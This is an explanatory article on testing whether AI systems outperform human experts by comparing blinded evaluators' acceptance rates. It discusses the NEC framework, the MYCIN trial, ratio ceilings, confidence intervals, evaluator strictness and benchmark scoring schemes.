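# Measuring superhuman AI performance against a human expert's acceptance rate

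## The blind test behind the measure

One way to test whether an AI system does a job better than a human expert is to have a second expert judge work from both, without knowing who made it, and compare how often the judge accepts each one's work. Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2023) formalized this comparison as a test in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*. The eight researchers worked at NEC Laboratories Europe, and the paper's first version dates from 2022. They were mainly interested in explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons along with their answers, but they also wanted a test that would still work once a system outperformed people at its task.

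The usual test of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) cannot show that the program is better than the people who labeled the test data. Testers have people label some inputs, then count how often the program's labels match the human ones. Suppose the annotators label 1,000 photographs and get 50 of them wrong. A program that labels every photograph correctly scores 95%, while a program that reproduces the annotators' answers, mistakes included, scores 100%. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) make the more general argument that treating human labels as the truth assumes that humans are superior.

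Xu and his co-authors also found a partial way round it that needs no perfect answer key. Two annotators agree at least as often as both are right. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. With many annotators, the square root of their average agreement is therefore roughly an upper limit on their average accuracy. If pairs of annotators agree 81% of the time, the average annotator can be right at most about 90% of the time. The program's agreement with the annotators' pooled label gives a lower limit on the program's accuracy. If that lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the program beats the average annotator. By this method, Xu and his colleagues judged several existing language classifiers to be superhuman with high probability.

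But the floor holds only if, where the pooled label is wrong, the program is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the same wrong one. A program trained on the same annotators' labels might well have learned to make their mistakes, and then the floor would no longer hold.

The method also needs answers that either match or don't. A poster by Saralajew and colleagues, which has the same title as their paper, shows two captions for one photograph. The reference caption describes a batter getting ready to swing while the umpire looks on, and the system's caption is "Two men playing baseball". The system's caption doesn't match the reference, but nothing in it is obviously false, so someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

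### How the test runs

The test involves three parties. The evaluator, whom Saralajew and colleagues call the lead expert (L), picks the tasks and judges the solutions. The baseline expert (E) is a human who solves some of the tasks. The system (S) is the AI under test and solves the rest.

Each round begins when the evaluator chooses a task from an agreed domain. The task goes at random to either the baseline expert or the system, and that solver returns a solution with no name attached. The evaluator accepts or rejects the solution under the approval guidelines, the written rules for what counts as acceptable. The experimenters record the verdict and which solver it belongs to, but don't tell that solver the result.

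The paper's example is the inspection of medical laboratories. A leading laboratory anonymously sends test specimens to a second laboratory, checks the reports it gets back, and calculates an acceptance rate. It doesn't know that a human analyst handled some of the specimens and a machine handled the others. The experimenters do, so they can calculate a separate acceptance rate for each and compare them. This is an easy case for the test because the leading laboratory knows what specimens it sent. An evaluator of legal advice or image captions has much less information to check answers against.

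In the paper's blind test, the evaluator isn't supposed to know that there are two solvers, or that one of them is a machine. Saralajew and colleagues want this because an evaluator who knows an AI is involved may be biased against it, and they cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on how people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Both solvers must also use the same well-defined language for tasks and solutions, and the evaluator must not be able to tell them apart by their wording. That language can include an entry for "no solution", so the evaluator still has something to judge if the AI crashes or the expert is stumped.

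The results depend heavily on the approval guidelines. Acceptance means only that a solution conforms to them, and a rejected solution may still have correct parts. For example, a right answer can fail because its explanation is inadequate. The evaluator will use personal taste to decide whatever the guidelines leave open. A careless evaluator who accepts everything would give both solvers a perfect rate, and the experimenters would conclude that the system performs exactly like the expert. As a check, Saralajew and colleagues suggest mixing in tasks with known solutions to see whether the evaluator is following the guidelines.

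The evaluator need not be able to solve the tasks, but must be able to judge a task and solution together, even if that takes a long time. The paper's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can check a predicted structure by experiment, slowly, whether or not they could have predicted it themselves. When there is no experiment and the only check is the evaluator's own understanding, the requirement is hard to meet for a system that is better than every human, because the evaluator has to recognise the merit of an answer that no colleague would have given.

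### The two acceptance rates

The arithmetic is simple. Each verdict is a 1 if the evaluator accepts and a 0 if the evaluator rejects, and a solver's acceptance rate is the average of its verdicts. Write L(τ, σ) for the verdict on solution σ to task τ. If the system solved n_S tasks and the baseline expert solved n_E, then

p_S = (1/n_S) × the sum of L(τ, S(τ)) over the system's tasks

p_E = (1/n_E) × the sum of L(τ, E(τ)) over the expert's tasks

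where S(τ) and E(τ) are the solutions that the system and the expert returned.

Each task goes to only one solver, so the two sums run over different tasks. If the expert gets the harder tasks by chance, p_E falls regardless of skill. Random assignment evens out the difficulty over many tasks, but it may not over twenty.

Saralajew and colleagues list three possible outcomes. If p_S is far below p_E, the system performs worse than the expert. If the two are about equal, it behaves like the expert. If p_S is far above p_E, the system "exhibits superhuman abilities", where superhuman means better than the particular expert used as the baseline.

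The definition doesn't specify how far the system's acceptance rate, p_S, must exceed the expert's, p_E, for the system to count as superhuman. Suppose the evaluator accepts 42 of the system's 60 solutions and 33 of the expert's 60, so that p_S is 0.70 and p_E is 0.55. One reader could call that "like the expert" and another "superhuman", and the definition doesn't settle which is right. It also sets no number of tasks and includes no test for whether chance could have produced the difference. Elsewhere, the paper combines the two rates into an acceptance ratio, p_S/p_E, but gives no cut-off for that either.

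### From imitation to acceptance

The design goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a more definite one based on a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough for an average interrogator to have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

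Turing saw that the game might be unfair to the machine. He wrote that a man pretending to be a computer would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a man because it thinks in a very different way. He called this objection very strong but said nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the game well anyway. That answer is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't help in measuring superhuman work, because the game rewards hiding what the machine does better than people. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. A machine that gave the correct sum instantly would be better at adding but easier to identify as a machine.

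Half a century later, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum narrowed the game to expertise. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) proposed a test with two players, a computer and an elite scientist, engineer or doctor who belongs to the US National Academies. Another member from the same field poses problems, asks for explanations and theories, and then says which player is human. The organisers repeat the test in three fields, and the computer passes if the judge in at least one of them can't choose reliably. They may restrict the conversation to the field's jargon so that general fluency doesn't affect the judgement.

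Saralajew and colleagues build on this version, keeping its expert judge, narrow domain and restricted language. But an identity test fails once the computer surpasses the human expert, as Feigenbaum noticed. He called it a paradox that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from the elite human, and so would lose the test, because it would offer sound theories and solutions that no human had yet reached.

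The NEC group stopped asking the judge who made the answer and asked only whether it was acceptable. A solution can then differ from a human's in any way, provided it meets the guidelines, and the test compares two acceptance rates instead of giving a pass or fail. This doesn't entirely remove Feigenbaum's paradox. If the system's work is so good that no human could have done it, an alert evaluator may suspect a machine, which weakens the blinding in the very case the test is supposed to detect. Not telling evaluators about the AI makes them less likely to suspect one, though this may help less now than in 2022, when fewer people assumed that any unsigned work might have come from an AI.

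### An older trial on the same lines

Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford ran a very similar test more than forty years earlier. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared physicians with MYCIN, a program that recommended antimicrobial drugs for serious infections, on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, five from faculty specialists in infectious disease, one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged them all, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer had taken part.

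Each evaluator first wrote down their own recommendation, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. If the first two ratings count as acceptance, the evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and an average of 55.5% of those from the five faculty specialists, so in the later notation p_S is 0.65 and p_E is 0.555. Whether that is "far above" depends a good deal on which specialist is used for comparison, since MYCIN had 52 acceptances out of 80, the best specialist 50 and the weakest 34. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but that calculation included the student, at 30%, and doesn't by itself show that MYCIN beat the specialists. They claimed only that the program compared favourably with the specialists, and they named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation.

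The history of this trial also supports both the blinding and the human baseline. MYCIN's developers recount in *The Problem of Evaluation* that they had already run two studies, on bloodstream infections, in which the evaluators knew they were judging a program. Both times, the evaluators approved about 75% of its advice. The team was discouraged, having hoped for at least 90%, but didn't know what a human expert would have scored. The evaluators also seemed harder on a computer than they would have been on a colleague; one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". When the third study had human advice judged in the same way, 90% looked like a target that specialists couldn't meet either, at least on hard cases.

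The test also revealed a problem with the guidelines, which told evaluators to judge the choice of drug and ignore the dose. On 22 occasions, an evaluator gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient. The developers suspected that the doses printed alongside the drugs had swayed them. Any two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time, so a specialist's middling score may reflect disagreement among evaluators as much as the quality of the prescriptions.

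### A proposal without data

*A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, by Saralajew and colleagues, contains definitions, a discussion of the assumptions and two sketches of how the test might apply, but no measurements. It appeared as a workshop paper at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2022. The version for a workshop at the 2023 AAAI conference is five pages long, including references.

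The second sketch is an experiment on colour-blindness. A neural network and a person with normal colour vision each name the numeral hidden in a pattern of coloured dots. The evaluator has a slight colour deficit, needs a long look to see such numerals, and may accept an answer only after seeing the numeral too. The evaluator judges under time pressure, first without an explanation and then with one that highlights where the numeral lies. Any rise in the acceptance rate measures how useful the explanations are.

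In the paper, Saralajew and colleagues describe running this experiment as their next step. In their 2023 poster, they nonetheless conclude that machine explanations "can be as good as human explanations", so that a colour-blind evaluator would get adequate help from an AI model. They report no acceptance rates or number of participants there, so the claim is best read as what they expected to find.

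## Turning two acceptance rates into one number

Saralajew and colleagues combine the two acceptance rates in the part of their paper that treats ordinary classification accuracy as a special case of the test. They define the accuracy of a system S in the eyes of an evaluator L as

acc_L(S) = p_S / p_E

The acceptance ratio is the system's acceptance rate divided by the expert's. A ratio of 1 means the evaluator accepts the system's work as often as the expert's. In the MYCIN trial, the rates were 65% for the system and 55.5% for the experts, which gives a ratio of 1.17.

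### Why ordinary accuracy stops at 1

To get from this ratio to ordinary accuracy, start with a labelled test set. Each item has an input x and a label y. A human expert wrote the label, so y can stand for the baseline expert's solution to the task x. Now give the evaluator the simplest possible guideline: accept a solution if it is identical to y, and otherwise reject it. The expert's solutions are the labels themselves, so the evaluator accepts every one of them and p_E = 1. Then

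acc_L(S) = p_S / 1 = p_S

and p_S is the share of inputs on which the system's answer matches the label, which is what people normally mean by accuracy.

Under this guideline the ratio can't go above 1, because p_S is a share and the denominator is 1. So this kind of ratio can't show superhuman performance, however good the system is.

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs with 50 wrong labels, the flawless program gets a ratio of 0.95. If the evaluator looks at each photograph and accepts only correct labels, the annotators' rate drops to 0.95, the program's rises to 1, and the ratio becomes 1.05. The ratio changes only because the human labels are no longer treated as right by definition.

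Saralajew and colleagues also point out that when an evaluator judges labels instead of matching them, the rejected labels are the ones on which human experts disagree. The expert's rejection rate, 1 − p_E, is then a rough measure of how uncertain the labels are. It doesn't separate plain mistakes from cases where two competent people would differ.

### The expert's rate sets a ceiling

Even when the evaluator judges each answer on its merits, the ratio p_S/p_E can't exceed 1/p_E, because p_S can't exceed 1. The same limit applies in medical research to the risk ratio, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* that the risk ratio in any given study can't exceed one divided by the baseline rate, though a few textbooks give its range as zero to infinity.

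| Expert's acceptance rate | Highest possible acceptance ratio |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.11 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |

Ratios from different experiments are hard to compare because the highest possible ratio depends on the expert's acceptance rate. A flawless system gets 1.11 against an expert whose work the evaluator accepts 90% of the time, while a system accepted only 30% of the time gets 1.5 against an expert accepted 20% of the time. A system can be "four times" as accurate as doctors only if the doctors are right no more than a quarter of the time. A stricter evaluator raises the highest possible ratio by accepting less of the expert's work.

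The ceiling rules out any universal cut-off for "superhuman" on this scale. If the cut-off were 1.2, no system could qualify against an expert with an acceptance rate above 83%. The ratio can fall to 0 against any expert who has some work accepted. If the evaluator rejects everything the expert submits, the ratio is undefined.

### Four ways to compare the same rates

Suppose the evaluator accepts 96% of the system's solutions and 90% of the expert's. There are at least four standard ways to express the gap:

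| Summary | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.96 − 0.90 | 0.06 | How many more acceptable solutions per task would the system provide? |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.96 / 0.90 | 1.07 | How many times as often does the evaluator accept the system's work? |
| Rejection ratio | 0.10 / 0.04 | 2.5 | How many times as often does the evaluator reject the expert's work? |
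| Odds ratio | (0.96/0.04) / (0.90/0.10) | 2.67 | By what factor are the system's odds of acceptance higher? |

All four always rank the two solvers in the same order, but they can make the lead sound far more or less impressive. For example, "accepted 7% more often" and "the expert's work was rejected two and a half times as often" can describe the same verdicts.

The physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps took up this problem in her 1958 article *Shall we count the living or the dead?* Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* that she recommended counting the failures when a treatment is helpful, because those are the cases the treatment could have changed. If a vaccine never causes polio, the percentage fall in polio cases is the share of would-be patients whom it protected, whereas the percentage rise in people without polio has no such meaning.

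One way to combine the two acceptance rates is to compare rejections. If, out of 100 tasks, the evaluator rejects ten of the expert's solutions and four of the system's, the system has 60% fewer rejections. This means the system succeeded on 60% of the tasks the expert failed, provided it never fails where the expert succeeds. That assumption may be wrong, because an AI system's mistakes may be quite unlike a person's. The system might have succeeded on all ten tasks the expert failed, but failed on four that the expert found easy. Both cases give the same acceptance rates, so the experimenters can tell them apart only if the expert and the system attempted the same tasks.

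The choice also depends on how serious a rejection is. The supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* discusses measures that magnify small gains near a limit. It says such gains are hard to achieve and very valuable when they mean lives saved or aircraft accidents prevented, but may be worth nothing elsewhere. Someone checking prescriptions would probably care most that rejections fell from ten per hundred to four, while an editor who needs usable captions might only want to know that there are six more per hundred.

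Odds are acceptances divided by rejections, so they are 24 to 1 for the system here and 9 to 1 for the expert, which gives an odds ratio of 2.67. The odds ratio has no ceiling, and swapping "accept" and "reject" changes it to its reciprocal, 0.375. The acceptance ratio has neither property. However, readers easily take an odds ratio of 2.67 to mean that the evaluator is 2.67 times as likely to accept the system's work, when the true figure is 1.07. The two ratios are close only when acceptance is rare, which it shouldn't be for a competent expert.

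The same supplement also proves that the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the acceptance ratio. In one experiment from its review, people trying to spot deepfakes were right 66% of the time alone and 73% of the time with a computer's help. That improvement is 1.11 as a ratio of accuracies and 1.39 as an odds ratio.

A ratio alone also doesn't show how high the two rates are. *What's the Risk*, an introduction to these measures for medical readers, compares 0.2% against 0.1% with 90% against 45%. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second. Chao and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute difference alongside the ratio. Reporting p_S and p_E themselves would be even better, since a reader can calculate all four summaries from them.

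### How much could be luck

An acceptance rate from 50 tasks is an estimate of the rate over all the tasks the solver might have faced. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For a ratio, statisticians generally work with the logarithm because the ratio's scale is lopsided, with results worse than the expert's confined between 0 and 1 and better results anywhere above 1.

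Write a_S and a_E for the numbers of solutions the evaluator accepted, out of n_S and n_E. The standard error of the log of the ratio, which *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives for risk ratios in general, is approximately

SE = √(1/a_S − 1/n_S + 1/a_E − 1/n_E)

and the 95% interval runs from (p_S/p_E) × e^(−1.96 × SE) to (p_S/p_E) × e^(1.96 × SE).

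Suppose the evaluator accepts 90% of the system's work and 80% of the expert's, a ratio of 1.125. With 50 tasks each, the counts are 45 and 40, and

SE = √(1/45 − 1/50 + 1/40 − 1/50) ≈ 0.085

The factor e^(1.96 × 0.085) is about 1.18. Dividing and multiplying 1.125 by it gives an interval from 0.95 to 1.33, so the expert might be better than the system. With 200 tasks each, the standard error halves and the interval is 1.04 to 1.22. The system is then fairly clearly ahead, though its lead could be small. In the earlier example of 42 out of 60 acceptances against 33 out of 60, the ratio is 1.27 and the interval is 0.96 to 1.69, so luck remains a reasonable explanation.

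Experimenters can do this calculation before they start, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests of language models. If the observed rates are exactly 90% and 80%, the lower end of the interval reaches 1 at about 100 tasks each. But planning for 100 is risky, because even if the true rates are 90% and 80%, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time, and the experiment will then fail to detect the difference. With 200 tasks each, the chance of detecting it rises to about four in five.

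The usual formula for the interval works badly when the ratio is near its maximum. With 50 tasks each, the upper end of the interval was 1.33, yet the ratio can't exceed 1.25 if the expert's true rate is 80%. Chao and colleagues show that this can happen because the formula ignores the maximum. In this example the maximum is itself uncertain, since 40 acceptances out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 91%, which puts the maximum ratio between 1.10 and 1.45.

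A perfect score causes a worse problem. If the evaluator accepts all 50 of the system's solutions, the system's part of the formula is 1/50 − 1/50 = 0, as if 50 successes proved that the system never fails. Better intervals exist. According to *Compbdt*, an article about software for comparing diagnostic tests, Martín-Andrés and Álvarez-Hernández compared 73 intervals for a ratio of two proportions. The best one added 0.5 to the observed counts and then used an approximation to the score method.

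### Give both solvers the same tasks

The calculation so far fits the NEC design, in which each task goes to only one solver. Experimenters can get a more precise comparison from the same number of verdicts if both solvers attempt every task. Hard tasks then count against both solvers, and neither can fall behind because it was assigned harder ones.

Miller gives the arithmetic for two language models answering the same questions, and it applies equally to a system and an expert. If SE_S and SE_E are the standard errors of the two acceptance rates, the standard error of their difference is

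SE_paired = √(SE_S² + SE_E² − 2 × SE_S × SE_E × r)

where r is the correlation between the two solvers' verdicts across tasks. The more they succeed and fail on the same tasks, the larger r is and the smaller the error.

Suppose both solvers attempt the same 100 tasks. The evaluator accepts both solutions on 78 tasks, only the system's on 12, only the expert's on 2 and neither on 8. The acceptance rates are again 90% for the system and 80% for the expert, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, and the correlation between the two solvers' results is 0.5. Accounting for the pairing nearly halves the variance of the difference between the rates (the square of its standard error), from 0.0025 to 0.0013.

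The acceptance ratio benefits in the same way. Its paired standard error on the log scale is

SE = √((12 + 2) / (90 × 80)) ≈ 0.044

where 12 and 2 are the tasks on which the verdicts differed. The 95% interval for the ratio narrows from 1.00–1.27 to 1.03–1.23. To match that with separate tasks, each solver would need about 186 of them.

Testers of language models can reduce noise further by having a model answer each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together let a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller than it otherwise could. Averaging helps less when comparing a model with a human, because a person who has just solved a task can't come to it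 fresh a second time.

Pairing makes it harder to keep the test blind. An evaluator who receives two answers to one task will realise that there are two solvers, which the NEC group wanted to conceal. The experimenters could space the two answers weeks apart. They could also include several human solvers, as the MYCIN trial did with its ten prescriptions per case, so that one more unsigned answer wouldn't arouse suspicion. Sending the two answers to different evaluators would also conceal this, but one solver might then get the more lenient evaluator.

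### One evaluator's opinion, measured very precisely

These intervals treat every verdict as independent. If the question is how experts in general would judge the work, two hundred verdicts from one evaluator aren't independent, because they all reflect that person's standards. They measure those standards precisely but provide no evidence of whether a colleague would apply the same ones.

Miller describes a similar problem with test questions, which can be grouped by passage as verdicts are grouped by evaluator. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. In Miller's example, accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

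Suppose four evaluators each judge 50 solutions from the system and 50 from the expert. Overall, they accept 90% of the system's solutions and 80% of the expert's. The system's lead is 22 percentage points with the first evaluator, 14 with the second, 6 with the third and −2 with the fourth. If the experimenters pool the verdicts without regard to who gave them, the 95% interval for the difference is 3 to 17 points. If they treat the evaluators as a sample from a larger population of experts, the interval is −6 to 26 points. The average lead is 10 points in both cases, but four evaluators who differ this much can't establish whether other experts would favor the system.

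Radiologists have well-developed terms for this, because their studies often have a few readers interpret many scans. The conclusions of a fixed-reader analysis apply only to the readers who took part, while those of a random-reader analysis extend to similar readers, so the interval has to allow for differences between readers. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* advises using at least four readers, and preferably more, to generalise to others. With fewer, it recommends a fixed-reader analysis.

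The choice between a fixed-reader and a random-reader analysis can change a study's findings. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated the quality of scans made with different software. The researchers used a fixed-reader analysis because they had so few observers. When they also tried a random-reader analysis, the intervals widened, and two of one new method's advantages on full-dose scans were no longer significant.

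Four raters may be far too few where opinions vary a lot. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters each item needs once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. By one measure of error, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on the DICES dataset and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxicity ratings. Few studies could afford 100 specialists, so an acceptance test in a field with that much disagreement could support a claim only about its own evaluators.

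### Deciding in advance what "far above" means

Researchers could define "far above" by using a margin, as in medical trials. They would decide how large a difference matters before seeing any results, then check where the whole confidence interval lies relative to that margin.

With a margin of 5 percentage points, there are several possible findings. If the whole interval for p_S − p_E is above −5 points, the system is non-inferior, meaning no worse than the expert by more than the margin. If the interval is above zero, the system is superior. "Far above" could then mean that the interval is entirely above +5 points. For observed rates of 90% and 80%, with separate tasks and no allowance for differences between evaluators, the result depends on the size of the experiment:

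| Tasks per solver | 95% interval for the difference | Finding with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −4 to 24 points | Non-inferior |
| 200 | 3 to 17 points | Superior |
| 400 | 5.1 to 14.9 points | Superior by more than the margin |

The margin also gives a meaning to "behaves like the expert", the middle outcome in the NEC definition. For that outcome, the whole interval should fit between −5 and +5 points, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two solvers are alike. With 50 tasks each and acceptance rates around 80 or 90%, the interval is more than 20 points wide, too wide to meet this requirement. The experiment will often be too small to support a conclusion.

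*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows the procedure in use. The researchers compared an AI system with the first human reader of each mammogram on the share of cancers found and the share of healthy women correctly cleared. They measured both against the women's outcomes up to 39 months later, so no evaluator's judgement was involved. Before the study began, its management group had agreed on a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. The researchers planned to test for superiority only if the system passed the non-inferiority test. Running the two tests in this fixed order doesn't require a stricter significance threshold.

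Fixing the margin beforehand matters because almost any positive result is "far above" by some standard chosen afterwards. An advocate for the system in the 200-task experiment could say that a 3-point lead is large in this field, and a sceptic could ask for 10 points.

Some researchers set the margin as a ratio. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020), which is about comparing computer systems, gives the example of declaring two systems different only if the interval for the ratio of their means lies entirely below 0.97 or above 1.03. Anyone doing this with acceptance rates should first check that the margin is attainable. Against an expert at 96%, the ratio can't exceed about 1.04, and a lead of 5 points is impossible. A margin on rejections is still attainable, such as requiring that the evaluator reject the system's work at most half as often as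 the expert's. But rejections are then so rare that it would take nearly 600 separate tasks per solver just to show that an observed rate of 2% is lower than one of 4%.

Another safeguard is to run the comparison on two samples that shouldn't differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan that includes a null test, in which the tester compares two samples from the same model. An acceptance test could do the same by splitting the expert's own work into two unsigned batches. If the ratio of their acceptance rates is 1.2, something is wrong with the procedure or there are too few tasks.

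### When the evaluator gives marks

If an evaluator gives each solution a mark instead of accepting or rejecting it, dividing the system's average mark by the expert's makes sense only if zero on the scale means a complete absence of the thing measured. The supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* illustrates this with temperature: 100°F is not twice as hot as 50°F, because zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary.

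Marks out of five have the same defect. If the system averages 4 and the expert 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the ratio is 2. If the same scale is renumbered from 0 to 4, the averages become 3 and 1, and the ratio becomes 3. Acceptance rates avoid this problem because a rate of zero means the evaluator accepted nothing. According to the supplement, proportions still don't strictly meet the requirements for ratios, because a percentage can't always be doubled, but it uses ratios of them anyway on the grounds that they are often useful.

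Researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games ran into the zero problem early. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a collection of these games as a test, considered dividing each program's score by that of a player pressing buttons at random. In *Freeway*, the random player scores almost nothing, so the normalised scores of learning programs ran into the thousands. In *Asteroids*, no learning program got above 1. The measure that later became standard uses the random player as the zero and a human as the unit:

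human-normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

*Pong* shows why subtracting the random score is necessary. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores as −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a professional human. A program that scores −10 plays better than chance, but its raw ratio to the human score is −0.68, which is meaningless. Its normalised score is 10.7/35.3, or about 0.30. The normalised score in *Pong* cannot exceed about 1.18, because a perfect game ends 21–0. In games with no such limit, a program can score many times the human figure.

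Averaging across games gives the most weight to games that are easy for computers and hard for people, as *The Reactor* (2017) observed. Some researchers responded by capping each game's score at 1, the human level. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes this capped score as a measure of how completely a program has surpassed human performance. The cap keeps one very high score from dominating the average, but a program that just matches the human in every game gets the same result as one that is ten times better.

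A more recent benchmark makes nearly the same trade. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games that come without instructions, and it scores AI systems by how few actions they need. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. The human figure is the upper median among first-time players who completed the level, which means third place out of four or five.

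ARC Prize originally capped each level at 100% and took the second-best human as the baseline. It changed both rules in April 2026. As ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a player could beat the baseline comfortably on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because the cap left no way to make up for the weak level. The cap on a level is now 115%. (The formula in the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives the maximum as 115%.)

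Credit for superhuman efficiency on one level can offset a poor result on another, but the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%, and neither can the total. An AI that finishes every level in half the human's actions therefore gets 100%, the same as an AI that needs as many actions as the human.

A score of 100% doesn't guarantee that the AI matched the human on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. If the AI reaches the 115% cap on the first four levels, it can take about 19% more actions than the human on the last and still score 100%.

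## How the evaluator's strictness changes the result

The acceptance ratio is 1 if the evaluator accepts everything, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, and undefined if the evaluator rejects everything. Real evaluators are somewhere in between, and their strictness can change the ratio a great deal, even if they never make a mistake and the two solvers' work stays the same.

### Acceptance as a threshold

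Suppose a single number measures the quality of each solution. A solver does better on some tasks than on others, so the quality of its solutions varies, and a bell curve is a convenient way to represent this variation. The evaluator accepts every solution whose quality is above some threshold, and a stricter evaluator has a higher threshold.

This is the basic model of signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint lights and sounds. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The theory separates sensitivity (d′), which is the distance between two bell curves in units of their spread, from the criterion, which is where the observer puts the threshold. In an acceptance test, the evaluator is the observer, and the two curves represent the expert's work and the system's.

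If a solver's quality has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is t, then

acceptance rate = Φ((μ − t) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x.

In this example, the expert's work has a mean quality of 0 and the system's has a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If you picked one solution from each at random, the system's would be better about 64% of the time. The table shows what evaluators with five different thresholds would report. The rejection ratio is the expert's rejection rate divided by the system's, as before.

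| Threshold | Expert's acceptance rate | System's acceptance rate | Difference | Acceptance ratio | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 points | 1.02 | 3.66 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 points | 1.11 | 2.37 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.94 | 1.05 |

The acceptance ratio rises from 1.02 to 2.94 although neither solver has changed. At a threshold of 3, it would be 4.6. In this model, an experimenter could always get a bigger ratio by hiring a stricter evaluator.

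The rejection ratio moves the other way. With a very lenient evaluator, the system's acceptance rate is only 2% higher than the expert's, but the expert's work fails nearly four times as often. With a very strict one, the system's work passes about three times as often, but the two fail at almost the same rate. The difference in percentage points is largest in the middle and shrinks towards both ends. So whether the system's lead "grew" under tougher guidelines can depend on which measure a report uses.

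Health statisticians have found the same pattern. When an outcome becomes more common, the relative difference between two groups' rates of having it and the relative difference between their rates of avoiding it tend to change in opposite directions. *Race and Mortality Revisited* criticises the US National Center for Health Statistics for dealing with this by choosing one of the two measures. It argues that the same forces produce both differences, so it makes little sense to report that those forces have weakened when the other measure would show that they have strengthened. Similarly, an acceptance ratio that rises with the threshold is not evidence that the system has improved.

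Signal detection theory has a measure that stays the same in every row. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Then

d′ = z(p_S) − z(p_E)

d′ is 0.5 − 0 at a threshold of 0 and −1.5 − (−2) at a threshold of 2. Both equal 0.5, the true distance between the curves. Experimenters could compare results from a strict evaluator and a lenient one by reporting d′ instead of the ratio. But this only works if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and experimenters can't tell that from one pair of acceptance rates.

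A stricter evaluator also makes the result less precise. If the system and the expert each attempt 200 tasks, an evaluator at threshold 0 would accept about 138 of the system's solutions and 100 of the expert's, a ratio of 1.38 with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 1.63. An evaluator at threshold 2 would accept about 13 and 5. The ratio rises to 2.6, but the interval runs from 0.94 to 7.2, so the evidence for the higher figure is much weaker.

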